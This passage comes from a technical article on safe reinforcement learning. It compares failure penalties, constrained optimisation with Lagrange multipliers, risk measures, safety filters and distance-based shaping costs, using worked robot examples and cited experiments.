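The formula does make sense if the designer knows only that the rewards lie between −1 and 0. In the worst case, each step has a reward of −1 on the safe route and 0 on the risky one, which makes the break-even penalty 14/0.0956 ≈ 146. For this robot, the Minmax penalty is therefore the smallest one that works for every reward in the range.

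Later versions of the work are more careful. The poster *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. It uses diameter and controllability only to calculate lower and upper bounds on this penalty. It also reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents a method for learning a penalty and claims no exact threshold in its abstract.

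In that method, the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The method needs no settings beyond those of the learning algorithm. The difference stands in for (R_max − R_min) × D, and the method omits the division by controllability. The 2023 paper argues that this is exact in an environment without randomness. In a random environment, each accidental failure lowers the agent's estimates, which widens the difference and raises the next penalty.

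Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid with a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 at each step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaced the one it chose. They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It was larger when random actions were more common, but the failure rate still rose because the agent started next to the lava.

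The next experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with one task modified so that any collision ended the run. Adding the learned penalty to a standard learning algorithm greatly reduced its failure rate. Two methods that limit the expected cost separately from the reward still collided fairly often, even with the limit set to zero. The agent with the learned penalty still reached its goals but received less reward, partly because it was also rewarded for moving towards the goal and its routes were less direct.

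The method did worse on the original version of the task, in which a robot can drive through a hazard and continue. It was still safer than the alternatives during training, but it had difficulty collecting rewards. Each step inside a hazard brought a penalty equal to the full difference between the best and worst values, which was meant for a failure that happens only once.

### When every policy might fail

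The break-even penalty is the extra cost of the safer policy divided by the reduction in failure probability. In a system without randomness, a policy either fails or doesn't, so avoiding failure reduces the probability by 1 and the break-even penalty equals the extra cost. When actions can slip, the failure probabilities of two policies may differ by only a fraction of a per cent, so the break-even penalty can be arbitrarily large.

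A large penalty can also have effects that the theory for predictable systems rules out. Suppose each of the fourteen steps on the robot's long route now has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. The robot can also stay where it is, in which case someone has to carry it to the charger, at a cost equal to 100 steps.

| Failure penalty | Cheapest option | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 53 | Short route | 9.6 per cent |
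| 53 to 6,190 | Long route | 1.4 per cent |
| Above 6,190 | Refuse to move | 0 |

If a failure is about as bad as 1,000 steps, a designer who sets the penalty at 10,000 "to be safe" gets a robot that never goes anywhere. Staying put would be right for a robot carrying explosives, but not for a vacuum cleaner. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in systems where no policy can rule out failure, and suggest limiting the risk instead. A penalty is also a poor way to enforce a risk limit above zero, because at the critical penalty size, policies that exceed the limit score as well as policies that meet it.

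Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random systems. They call a state p-irrecoverable if every policy fails from it with probability at least p, and they assume that failure from any such state occurs within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ exceeds p, but they note that q cannot exceed p. These conditions can't both hold, so the extension as it stands never gives a usable penalty.

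A failure penalty can work if there is a clear gap between the safe and dangerous states. Suppose that the best policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time from every safe state, and that from every other state failure comes within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of 1.36 per step, about thirteen times the penalty without randomness. There is no such gap if the risk rises gradually from one state to the next, as it does for the walker near the drop.

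The planning paper *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a *dead end* as a state from which the agent can't reach its goal. This includes missed opportunities as well as crashes. In one of the paper's examples, someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a much cheaper airline flight involves a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the concert ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice.

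A finite penalty suits this case, but it can make a state worse than a dead end even when the goal is still reachable. Suppose the penalty for a dead end is 100, and the only available action in some state costs 10.1, reaches the goal one time in ten, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which exceeds the penalty. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur the penalty whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least as high. This makes sense for the concert, since deciding not to go costs the same as missing it, but less sense for a robot near a staircase, where stopping and falling should have different costs.

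### Infinite penalties

Some designers may feel that no finite penalty is large enough. An infinite penalty acts as a prohibition if at least one policy has a reach probability of exactly zero. Every policy with any risk of failure then has an infinite expected cost, and the agent chooses among the rest by their rewards.

If every policy carries some risk of failure, an infinite penalty gives them all an infinite expected cost. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of failure then scores the same as one with a 99 per cent chance, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

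Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with climbers on Mount Everest, who may regard the cost of dying as infinite but can't eliminate the risk. They propose finding the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the one with the lowest expected cost among them. They also show that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same choice. For the robot with two risky routes and no option to refuse, any penalty above 53 is high enough.

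The MaxSafe learning algorithm, from Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar order. It first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome, then maximises the return among the safest policies. The two rules differ when an agent can refuse to act. For a climber, Kolobov and colleagues' rule rejects staying at home because it gives no chance of reaching the summit, while a rule that considers only the probability of an unsafe outcome ranks staying at home first.

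Under both rules, the reward matters only when two policies are exactly tied. A robot following either rule would walk a thousand extra steps to reduce its reach probability from 1.391 to 1.390 per cent. Exact ties are also rare when the probabilities are estimates, so in practice the designer has to decide how small a difference to ignore. That decision brings back the trade-off between risk and reward that the infinite penalty was supposed to avoid.

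Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *The Weakest Link*. They train a small model to reason like a larger one, its teacher. After each word or part of a word, they calculate how improbable the small model's text so far is, on average, under the teacher. If this figure ever exceeds a threshold, the small model receives a penalty of n. They prove that as n grows towards infinity, the optimal policy stays within the threshold with probability one, provided that some policy has a finite value in the limiting case.

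The proviso matters because language models ordinarily give every possible next word some probability, however small, so a model that samples freely from all of them will occasionally break the limit. An infinite penalty would make every such model worth minus infinity. A penalty also shapes behaviour only in the situations that training covers. In the experiments, which necessarily used a finite penalty, the small models satisfied the limit almost all the time during training, but only about 80 per cent of the time on new problems.

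### How large penalties interfere with learning

The theorem that larger penalties are harmless applies to an agent that has already found the optimal policy. While an agent is still learning, a large penalty changes what it learns from its mistakes.

The original long route is perfectly safe for a competent robot, but suppose that a beginner has a 2 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake that causes a failure. Over fourteen steps it fails about 25 per cent of the time. If the penalty for failure is 100, the beginner's expected cost for the route is 37. Refusing to move still costs 100, so the beginner keeps trying and can improve. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises the expected cost to 259, and the beginner then does better by refusing to move. If it refuses, it never gets the practice that would bring the cost down to 14. The best policy is the same with either penalty, but the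 beginner is much less likely to find it with the larger one.

*Trajectory First* (2025) reports this behaviour in a robot that had to press a button. With a much larger collision penalty, an existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button and earned almost no reward. The paper's own method first searches for whole movements that complete the task, then begins ordinary training. Under the same penalty, all of its policies still pressed the button, though they earned less than with the smaller penalty. The task was therefore still worth doing, and the existing method failed because it never found a policy that completed it.

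A similar collapse can occur when a model loses points for wrong answers but can decline to answer. In simulations for *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the best policy answered about 47 per cent of questions, but training with the penalty produced one that answered none. An alternative that did not treat abstention as one of the model's actions captured 97 per cent of the achievable benefit.

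Large penalties also make rewards harder to measure. If the robot estimates the cost of the short route, which has a 0.1 per cent risk per step, from 1,000 runs, it will see about ten failures but could easily see seven or thirteen. With a penalty of 406, that variation changes the estimated cost by a little over one step. With a penalty of 40,600, it changes the estimate by about 127 steps, which hides any difference between a ten-step route and a twelve-step route with the same risk. The robot may still learn to avoid failure, but it will take much longer to learn which of the safe routes is quickest. This would help explain the slower progress that Thomas and colleagues saw with larger values of C.

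Neural networks add a further difficulty because Massiani and colleagues' theorem relies on the values inside the viability kernel being independent of those outside it. A network that learns a very low value for a state just past the ledge will tend to lower its estimates for the states just before the ledge too. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that it is then an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safe and optimal behaviour.

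A large failure penalty can be worse than no penalty. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained a group of agents to collect data and then move to set final positions. Failure meant not finishing the job and posed no physical hazard. Over 30 training runs for each method, agents trained with a large failure penalty took 106 steps on average, with wide variation between runs, compared with 28 steps for agents trained without a penalty. Agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty did best, at 18 steps. Algorithms normally adjust the size of this type of penalty during training.

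Massiani and colleagues expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. They point to methods from classical optimisation that start with a small penalty and increase it only as needed. The right scale varies between problems. In a small grid world with unsafe holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that the useful order of magnitude depended on the scale of the safety constraint and did not have to be huge.

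## Limiting or forbidding failure instead of pricing it

A designer who wants a robot to fail on at most 5 per cent of its runs can state that limit directly and leave the reward alone. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost for each state or move and a cost budget d, and the task is to find the policy that

maximises J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost. If a failure costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, then J_c(π) without discounting is the reach probability.

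The robot with two routes to its charger shows how a limit differs from a penalty. The short route takes ten steps and fails 9.6 per cent of the time, and the long one takes fourteen steps and never fails. Under a 5 per cent limit, a robot that always takes the same route has to take the long one. If it instead chooses at random and takes the short route on 52 per cent of its runs, it fails on 0.523 × 0.0956 = 5 per cent of them and averages 11.7 steps instead of 14. A constrained Markov decision process may therefore have no best policy without random choices, although an ordinary one always does.

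### The Lagrange multiplier is a penalty

The most common way to solve a constrained problem is to maximise

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one with the highest reward minus λ for every unit of cost. The multiplier is therefore a failure penalty. The designer chooses the budget, and the algorithm searches for the penalty by updating it after each round of training:

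λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)}

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot learns the best route for the current penalty in each round. At first it takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.0456, so λ rises by 4.56 per round. After eleven rounds λ is about 50, above the break-even penalty of 46, and the robot switches to the long route. This puts it under the limit, so λ drops to about 45 and the robot switches back. It then keeps alternating between the routes. Averaged over many rounds, it fails 5 per cent of the time, but in every round on the short route its reach probability is nearly twice the limit.

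Real agents change more gradually than this, but the problem is familiar. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) object that the Lagrangian method makes the policy safe only in the long run and guarantees little about the policies the agent follows during training.

Their alternative turns the budget for the whole run into an allowance L(x) for each state x. The starting state's allowance is at most the budget. In each state x, the agent may act only in ways that keep the immediate cost plus the average allowance of the next state at or below L(x). Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost can't exceed the budget.

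For example, suppose the robot from the tiled floor is on the edge tile two moves from the charger, with a 10 per cent limit on its risk of falling. Moving east carries a 5 per cent risk, so the next tile's allowance can be at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.053. The last move also carries a 5 per cent risk, so the direct route is permitted. With an 8 per cent limit, the next tile's allowance would be only 0.032, and the robot would have to go inland.

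Every policy that respects the allowances is within budget, including those the agent tries while searching for the best one. To construct the allowances, Chow and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the budget. They can prove that the allowances admit an optimal policy only if this starting policy is close enough to an optimal one.

### Lowering the penalty until the limit breaks

Geibel and Wysotzki approach the right penalty from the other direction. Their algorithm maximises

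ξV(x) − ρ(x)

where V is the value, ρ is the reach probability and ξ is a weight. It starts with ξ = 0, so that only risk matters, and learns the safest policy it can find. If even that policy breaks the limit, the designer knows at the outset that the limit is too strict. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, retraining each time, until the reach probability from some starting state exceeds the limit. When value and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a failure penalty of 1/ξ. Raising the weight from zero is then equivalent to lowering the penalty from infinity.

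They tried this on a 6 by 6 grid. Failure states filled two adjacent sides, 11 cells in all. One goal was diagonally next to the corner where these sides met, and the other was in the opposite corner. Each move went in one of the three unintended directions with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.9. The probability of reaching a failure state had to stay below 0.13 from each of the other 25 cells.

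The safest policy met the limit everywhere and had an average value of 0.442. It sometimes took the agent to the farther goal because the nearer one was beside the failure states. The highest-value policy averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit when the agent started from either of two cells. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere. Geibel and Wysotzki don't report its value, but it could have improved little on the safest policy, which already had 96 per cent of the highest possible value.

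This experiment discounted the value but not the risk, so learning was not guaranteed to converge. It converged anyway, and a version with discounted risk produced the same policy.

The algorithm considers only policies without randomness, partly to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. With the two routes and a 5 per cent limit, it would always choose the fourteen-step route, even though choosing randomly between the routes would save 2.3 steps on average. Many designers would accept that, because it is hard to justify a robot that randomly takes the riskier route on half its trips.

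### When the right penalty leaves every policy tied

A constrained problem of this kind has a correct multiplier, but knowing it may not be enough. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or enter a failure state for a reward of 1. Failure also brings a penalty P one step after the reward. The discount factor is 0.1, so the penalty is worth 0.1P when the reward arrives.

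Their formulas treat this as a single choice in which the agent fails with probability θ. They also discount the risk, so a failure one step away counts as 0.1 and the total risk is 0.1θ. If the limit on that risk is 0.01, the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1.

| Penalty | What the agent does if it maximises reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10 | Always fails |
| Exactly 10 | Anything, since every θ scores the same |
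| Above 10 | Never fails |

No penalty makes θ = 0.1 the only best policy. The correct multiplier is 10, because θ = 0.1 is among the best policies only at that value, but certain failure is then just as good. The critical penalty would still be 10 if the limit were 0.02 or 0.05. The robot with two routes has the same problem at its break-even penalty of 46, which is why it kept switching.

Unlike a positive limit, a limit of zero requires a policy never to leave the viability kernel, so it amounts to removing every action that would leave the kernel. The remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. A large enough finite penalty can also enforce the limit.

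A designer who uses a multiplier for a task that allows some risk should at least measure the final policy's reach probability before deploying it, because that probability can be wrong even when the average over training is correct.

### A cost budget is not a limit on the probability of failure

Suppose that each step in a hazard costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. One robot spends 25 steps in the hazard in every episode. Another avoids it in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all of the fortieth in it. Both have an average cost of exactly 25, but their probabilities of reaching the hazard in an episode are 100 per cent and 2.5 per cent.

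A budget can still enforce a probability limit if the designer uses the charges for safe and unsafe steps from *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier. That paper also calculates how much discounting weakens the guarantee. If the target is a failure probability of at most δ over T + 1 steps, a policy within the discounted budget fails with probability at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ for k from 0 to T.

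| Steps | Discount factor | Guaranteed limit for a 5 per cent target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 0.99 | 6.5 per cent |
| 500 | 0.999 | 6.5 per cent |
| 500 | 0.99 | None (the formula gives 150 per cent) |

Discounting gives late failures little weight, and in a long episode most failures may be late. The paper's humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second, so a ten-second episode has 500 steps. A designer can restore the full guarantee by dividing the allowance for each step by κ, but in the last row that would make the allowance thirty times smaller.

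The paper's experiments use a cost budget because training directly on the probability limit tended to stall. At each update, its method looks only at changes that should keep the policy within budget or bring it back, and seeks the one closest to the change that would most improve the reward. This doesn't depend on a multiplier adjusting over time.

It trained a humanoid to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum height for the robot's body, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. The policies worked on the real machines without further training. In simulation, they broke the limits much less often than policies trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and earned similar task rewards. In the squatting task, PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only if the penalty was the right size, which varied greatly between tasks. On the drone, raising the penalties made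 PPO's training unstable.

The experiments did not meet all the conditions of the paper's theorems, including the required number of trial runs per update, so the theorems do not guarantee the good behaviour the robots showed in them.

### How well algorithms keep to a budget

In Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, the aim is to correct violations sooner. The multiplier reacts only after the agent has gone over budget, so it is too small when a violation begins and may be too large once the agent has recovered. CSPO adds a temporary term to it:

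λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

where g is the amount by which the agent is over budget, ∇g measures how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a small change in the policy would remove the excess, the extra term is small, which helps to avoid overshooting. The term vanishes once the agent is back within budget, so it doesn't change the solution of the original problem.

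Experiments compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a budget of 25. CSPO's average cost was within the budget on all nine, and on most of them it earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within budget. PPO with an ordinary multiplier exceeded the budget on four tasks, usually by less than 2. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, a method called FOCOPS earned 43 per cent more reward than CSPO and also stayed within the budget.

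CSPO's average cost on the four navigation tasks was between 23.4 and 24.4. An agent that can gain reward by incurring cost will use nearly all of its budget, so a designer should set the budget at a level of harm that is acceptable on every run, not at a level the agent seems unlikely to reach.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, act before the agent reaches the limit. Their method, IP3O, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. If x is the expected cost minus the budget, the term is proportional to

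- x, when the agent is over budget
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), when it is under

Going under budget therefore earns a small bonus, which levels off at α so that the agent has little reason to become extremely cautious. The slope is the same on both sides of the limit, so the incentive doesn't change abruptly there.

The bonus can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose each further unit of cost brings the same extra reward, α is 0.5, and the term's overall weight is twice the correct multiplier. The agent then does best with a cost about 0.35 below the limit. This gap is negligible for a budget of 25 but would matter for a budget of 1.

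IP3O kept simulated running robots within a budget of 25 and earned good rewards with α = 0.5. On navigation tasks, with α = 0.1, it frequently went over budget but earned much more. Hazra and colleagues saw the same thing when they reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two of the running tasks. A designer who replaces a penalty with a budget may therefore still have to tune a number that trades safety against reward. CSPO also has such a number, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

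### Giving bad outcomes more weight

These budgets all limit the average cost, so a budget of 10 permits both a bump that is certain to happen and costs 10, and a 1 per cent chance of a fall that costs 1,000. Two other measures distinguish these cases by giving more weight to bad outcomes.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average cost over the worst fraction of runs, for example the worst 5 per cent. For the bump it is 10, because every run costs 10. For the fall, the worst 5 runs in 100 are one that costs 1,000 and four that cost nothing, so the average is 200.

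*Exponential cost* counts every run but exaggerates the expensive ones. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, use the form

(1/β) ln E[e^(βC)]

where C is the cost of a run, E is the average over runs, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. The bump again scores 10, whatever β is. The fall scores 17 with β = 0.001, 181 with β = 0.005 and 540 with β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the ordinary average of 10. As β grows, it approaches the worst case, 1,000.

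Both measures change the shape of a risk map. In the earlier corridor, a robot that slips on one move in five ends up either down a stairwell, at a cost of 1,000, or over a low step, at a cost of 10:

| Paces from the stairwell | Average cost | Average of the worst 5 per cent | Exponential cost, β = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 257 | 1,000 | 727 |
| 2 | 72 | 1,000 | 465 |
| 3 | 25 | 315 | 240 |
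| 4 | 14 | 83 | 93 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 | 30 |

A robot that avoids places with a map entry above 100 can come within two paces of the stairwell if the map shows average costs, but no closer than four paces if it shows either of the other two measures. The robot's slips and the cost of a fall are the same in all three columns.

The average of the worst 5 per cent of runs is the same at one pace as at two, because the robot falls on more than 5 per cent of runs in both places. Exponential cost depends on the unit of cost, so if the designer switches from pounds to pence without dividing β by 100, the robot becomes far more cautious. Both measures also depend heavily on rare events, so a learning agent needs many runs to estimate them.

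The two risk measures make a difference only when costs vary. If every failure ends the run and costs the same, and nothing else has a cost, both measures depend only on the probability of reaching a failure, and a policy with a higher probability never ranks as safer under either. Oh and colleagues add that limiting conditional value at risk, like limiting the average, can still allow failures on individual runs.

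### Forbidding failure with a safety filter

Where even rare failures are unacceptable, designers can put a safety filter between the agent and its motors. Lederer and colleagues write the filter's task as a small optimisation problem of finding the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. The agent can then pursue its reward without calculating any risk.

Some filters determine what is safe by simulating the next few seconds with a model of the system. Others use a safe set calculated in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and intervene at its boundary. For the car at 60 mph, such a filter would let the driver do anything until the pedestrian is 55 metres ahead and then brake fully.

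A *control barrier function* makes the intervention more gradual. It is a function B that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows only actions for which

B(next state) ≥ (1 − a) B(current state)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction a at each step. Take a slow robot that can stop at once, let B be its distance from a drop, and let a = 0.2. Five metres from the drop, the robot may move up to 1 metre closer in one step. One metre from the drop, it may move only 20 centimetres closer. If it proposes a half-metre step towards the drop, the filter allows the step at 5 metres and shortens it at 1 metre. With a = 1, the filter allows any step that doesn't take the robot over the edge.

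For a fast car, a suitable barrier function is the distance to the pedestrian minus the braking distance at the current speed. The distance alone is not valid, because it can still be large when the car can no longer stop in time. Finding a valid barrier function is difficult for complicated machines, and engineers often settle for one that covers only part of the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues show that, under certain smoothness conditions, the value function of an agent with a large enough failure penalty, minus a constant, is a barrier function for the whole kernel.

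Random disturbances weaken what a filter can promise. If they can be arbitrarily large, no filter can rule out failure, and Lederer and colleagues aim instead for a small chance of leaving the safe set at each step. They describe the safe set by a value function that estimates future failure cost, with the set's boundary at some level ξ̄. Their filter requires the exponential cost of the next state's value to be no more than a lower level ξ. The chance of crossing the boundary in one step is then at most

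e^(−β(ξ̄ − ξ))

With β = 2 and a gap of 3 between the levels, this is 0.25 per cent. Raising β improves the guarantee but also raises the exponential cost, which may leave no action that passes the test.

A small risk per step also adds up. At 0.25 per cent per step, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 1,000 steps is only 8 per cent. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. The true probability may be much higher, since the bound uses the worst-case risk at every step. If the designer knows a maximum size for the disturbances, a filter can give a guarantee that doesn't decay with time.

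### A perfect filter costs no final performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task if the agent trains with the filter switched on. Engineers have often assumed that filters do hurt performance. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing forbidden actions, so the filter keeps overriding it and the machine jerks back and forth.

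In every state of the largest possible safe set, a *perfect* filter, also called least-restrictive, leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe here if it keeps the system in that set with probability one.

The theorem has three parts. The agent never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, provided it runs with the same filter.

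The last part follows from the definition of the filter. Any policy that never leaves the safe set proposes only safe actions, so the filter doesn't alter it, and the agent can find it in the filtered environment. The filter also makes every policy safe. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe result without it.

The proof assumes that:

- every run starts in the safe set, which isn't empty
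- the system's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* policy. For the robot with two routes, a perfect filter blocks the short route, so the robot learns to take the fourteen-step route. No policy that never fails does better, but a robot that accepts the risk takes about four fewer steps. The theorem also covers only final performance, not how quickly the agent learns.

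The agent needs the same filter after training. In the filtered environment, an unsafe proposal has the same result as the safe action that replaces it, so training does not discourage unsafe proposals. If someone removes the filter to save computing time, the agent may carry out actions it proposed throughout training but never performed.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a wall. The system has too many dimensions for an exact calculation of the safe set, so they trained a neural network to estimate each state's safety and a fallback policy to keep the car safe. They used these in two kinds of filter:

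| Method | Failures during training | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that simulates the proposed action, then the fallback policy | None in either task | Equal to the best in the goal task, highest in the circling task |
| Filter that relies on the network's estimate | Some, but fewer than without a filter | At least as high as without a filter |
| No filter, but a failure ends the run | More than with either filter | Lower than the simulating filter's in the circling task |
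| CPO, a method with a cost budget | More than with either filter | Similar to no filter, after much longer training |

Each method had five training runs per task. In the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the reward for speed would otherwise draw the car towards the wall.

The simulating filter is provably valid in these tasks because a stopped car is safe, so the filter only has to check that the fallback policy can bring the car to a stop without a collision. The check also needs accurate predictions, which are easy to get when the environment is a simulation but much harder to get for a real car on a wet road.

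The filter that relied on the network's estimate is closer to what most engineers would have, and it failed to prevent some failures. An imperfect filter can brake too early or too late. If it brakes the car 80 metres from the pedestrian when 55 would do, it reduces performance, and the theorem no longer applies. If it brakes at 50 metres, the car is still travelling at about 18 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. The experiments suggest that a fairly good filter can preserve most of the benefit, but they covered only two tasks with one simulated car, which isn't enough to establish how good a filter has to be.

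### When to price, limit or forbid

A designer can combine these methods, for example by using a filter to prevent falls and a penalty to discourage scuffs. The choice for each kind of failure depends mainly on whether the designer can set a sensible penalty for the harm and whether the agent can avoid it completely.

| Situation | Suitable instrument | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm has a fair price in the same units as the reward, such as damage to furniture | Failure penalty | The penalty does not reveal how often failures will happen |
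| Mild failures recur and their damage adds up | Budget on expected cost | The agent may use the whole budget, and may do so in a few terrible runs |
| Some risk is unavoidable, and an operator or regulator has set a tolerable rate | Limit on reach probability | The final policy needs its own test, because a multiplier may not settle at the limit |
| Costs vary widely, and the rare worst cases matter most | Limit on conditional value at risk or exponential cost | Estimates need many runs, and failures remain possible |
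| Failure is unacceptable, a safe action is always available, and the disturbances have a known maximum | Safety filter | The guarantee is only as good as the model and the safe set |
| Failure is unacceptable, but every available action carries some risk | None of these is enough: change the task, the starting state or the machine | Minimising reach probability may lead the agent to do nothing |

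## Adding costs to the states around a hazard

A penalty that applies only at failure can come too late for a planner with a short horizon to avoid the failure. A car at 60 mph covers 27 metres in a second and needs 55 metres to stop once its brakes are on. If its planner looks one second ahead and only a collision has a cost, it predicts no cost from driving towards a pedestrian until they are 27 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits them at about 43 mph.

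A learning agent has a similar problem. On the tiled floor, each move along the edge carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall, so more than a third of robots would make twenty such moves without falling. Until its first fall, a robot gets the same reward at the edge as in the middle of the room. After that fall, simple learning algorithms pass the cost back only one tile at a time.

Designers therefore often add *shaping costs*, which are extra costs on states that aren't failures, to steer the agent away earlier.

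### Three costs based on distance

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated a robot arm as an object moving in a field of forces. The goal attracts the arm and obstacles repel it. The repulsion comes from a *potential*, a number that depends on the distance ρ to the nearest point of the obstacle:

U = ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ is at most ρ₀, and 0 beyond that

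Here η sets the strength of the field and ρ₀ its range. The potential is infinite at the obstacle's surface, and its downhill slope gives the force on the arm. Khatib designed the method for speed, because route planning was orders of magnitude slower than a robot's reactions. His controller updated its commands 225 times a second and could avoid moving obstacles that it detected with a camera.

Mobile robots commonly use *obstacle inflation*, which spreads a cost outwards from each occupied cell of a map. Nav2, an open-source navigation system, gives a cell a cost of

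c × e^(−k(d − r))

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and c is the top of the scale. If the robot's centre is closer than r, it has certainly hit something, and the cost is at or near its maximum. By default, according to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, k is 10 per metre and the cost stops 0.55 metres from the obstacle.

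Nav2's maintainers think most users make this field too narrow. Its *Tuning Guide* recommends a gentle slope across the full width of halls and aisles, so that routes stay near the middle. To produce one, the user has to lower k as well as widen the cut-off distance, since a higher k gives lower costs, as the ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* points out. The code in Nav2's *inflation_layer.hpp* (2026) stores costs as whole numbers up to about 250 and rounds down, so with k = 10 the cost is zero from about 0.55 metres beyond the robot's radius, whatever the cut-off. With k = 2, the field can extend 2.8 metres.

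If the cost falls more slowly with distance from a hazard, it stays higher in narrow gaps. A robot with a radius of 30 centimetres has 15 centimetres to spare on each side in the middle of a 90-centimetre doorway. The cost there is 22 per cent of the maximum with k = 10 and 74 per cent with k = 2.

A *barrier cost* grows without limit as the agent approaches the boundary of the failure set. Khatib's potential is one example. Another common choice is the logarithmic barrier, −μ ln(d/d₀), where μ is a weight and the cost applies at distances d below d₀. The table compares the three shapes, with η and μ equal to 1, both ranges equal to 2 metres, and k equal to 2. Distances are measured from the robot's edge.

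| Distance to the wall | Repulsive potential | Inflation, as a share of the maximum | Logarithmic barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 m | 1.1 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 m | 45 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 1 cm | 4,950 | 0.98 | 5.3 |

An infinite cost at the boundary keeps an agent out of the hazard only if the agent has to pass through the high-cost states on its way there. A robot that moves 15 centimetres per control step can go from 10 centimetres in front of the boundary to 5 centimetres past it. The highest logarithmic cost it incurs on the way is 3.0, and the logarithm is undefined past the boundary. A control barrier function avoids this problem because it restricts the agent's actions directly.

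### Two robots at the same distance from a wall

Suppose two robots are each 1 metre from a wall and moving at 1.5 metres per second, one towards the wall and the other away from it. Both can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so they need 1.125 metres to stop. The robot heading for the wall will hit it even if it brakes at once, while the other is in no danger. Yet all three formulas give both robots the same cost, because the only information they use about a robot is its distance from the wall.

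Khatib recommends choosing the range ρ₀ according to the robot's operating speed and how quickly it can slow down. For these robots, that means a range of more than 1.125 metres. But a field with that range also repels a robot that is moving at 0.3 metres per second and could stop in under 5 centimetres, as well as one that is driving away from the hazard.

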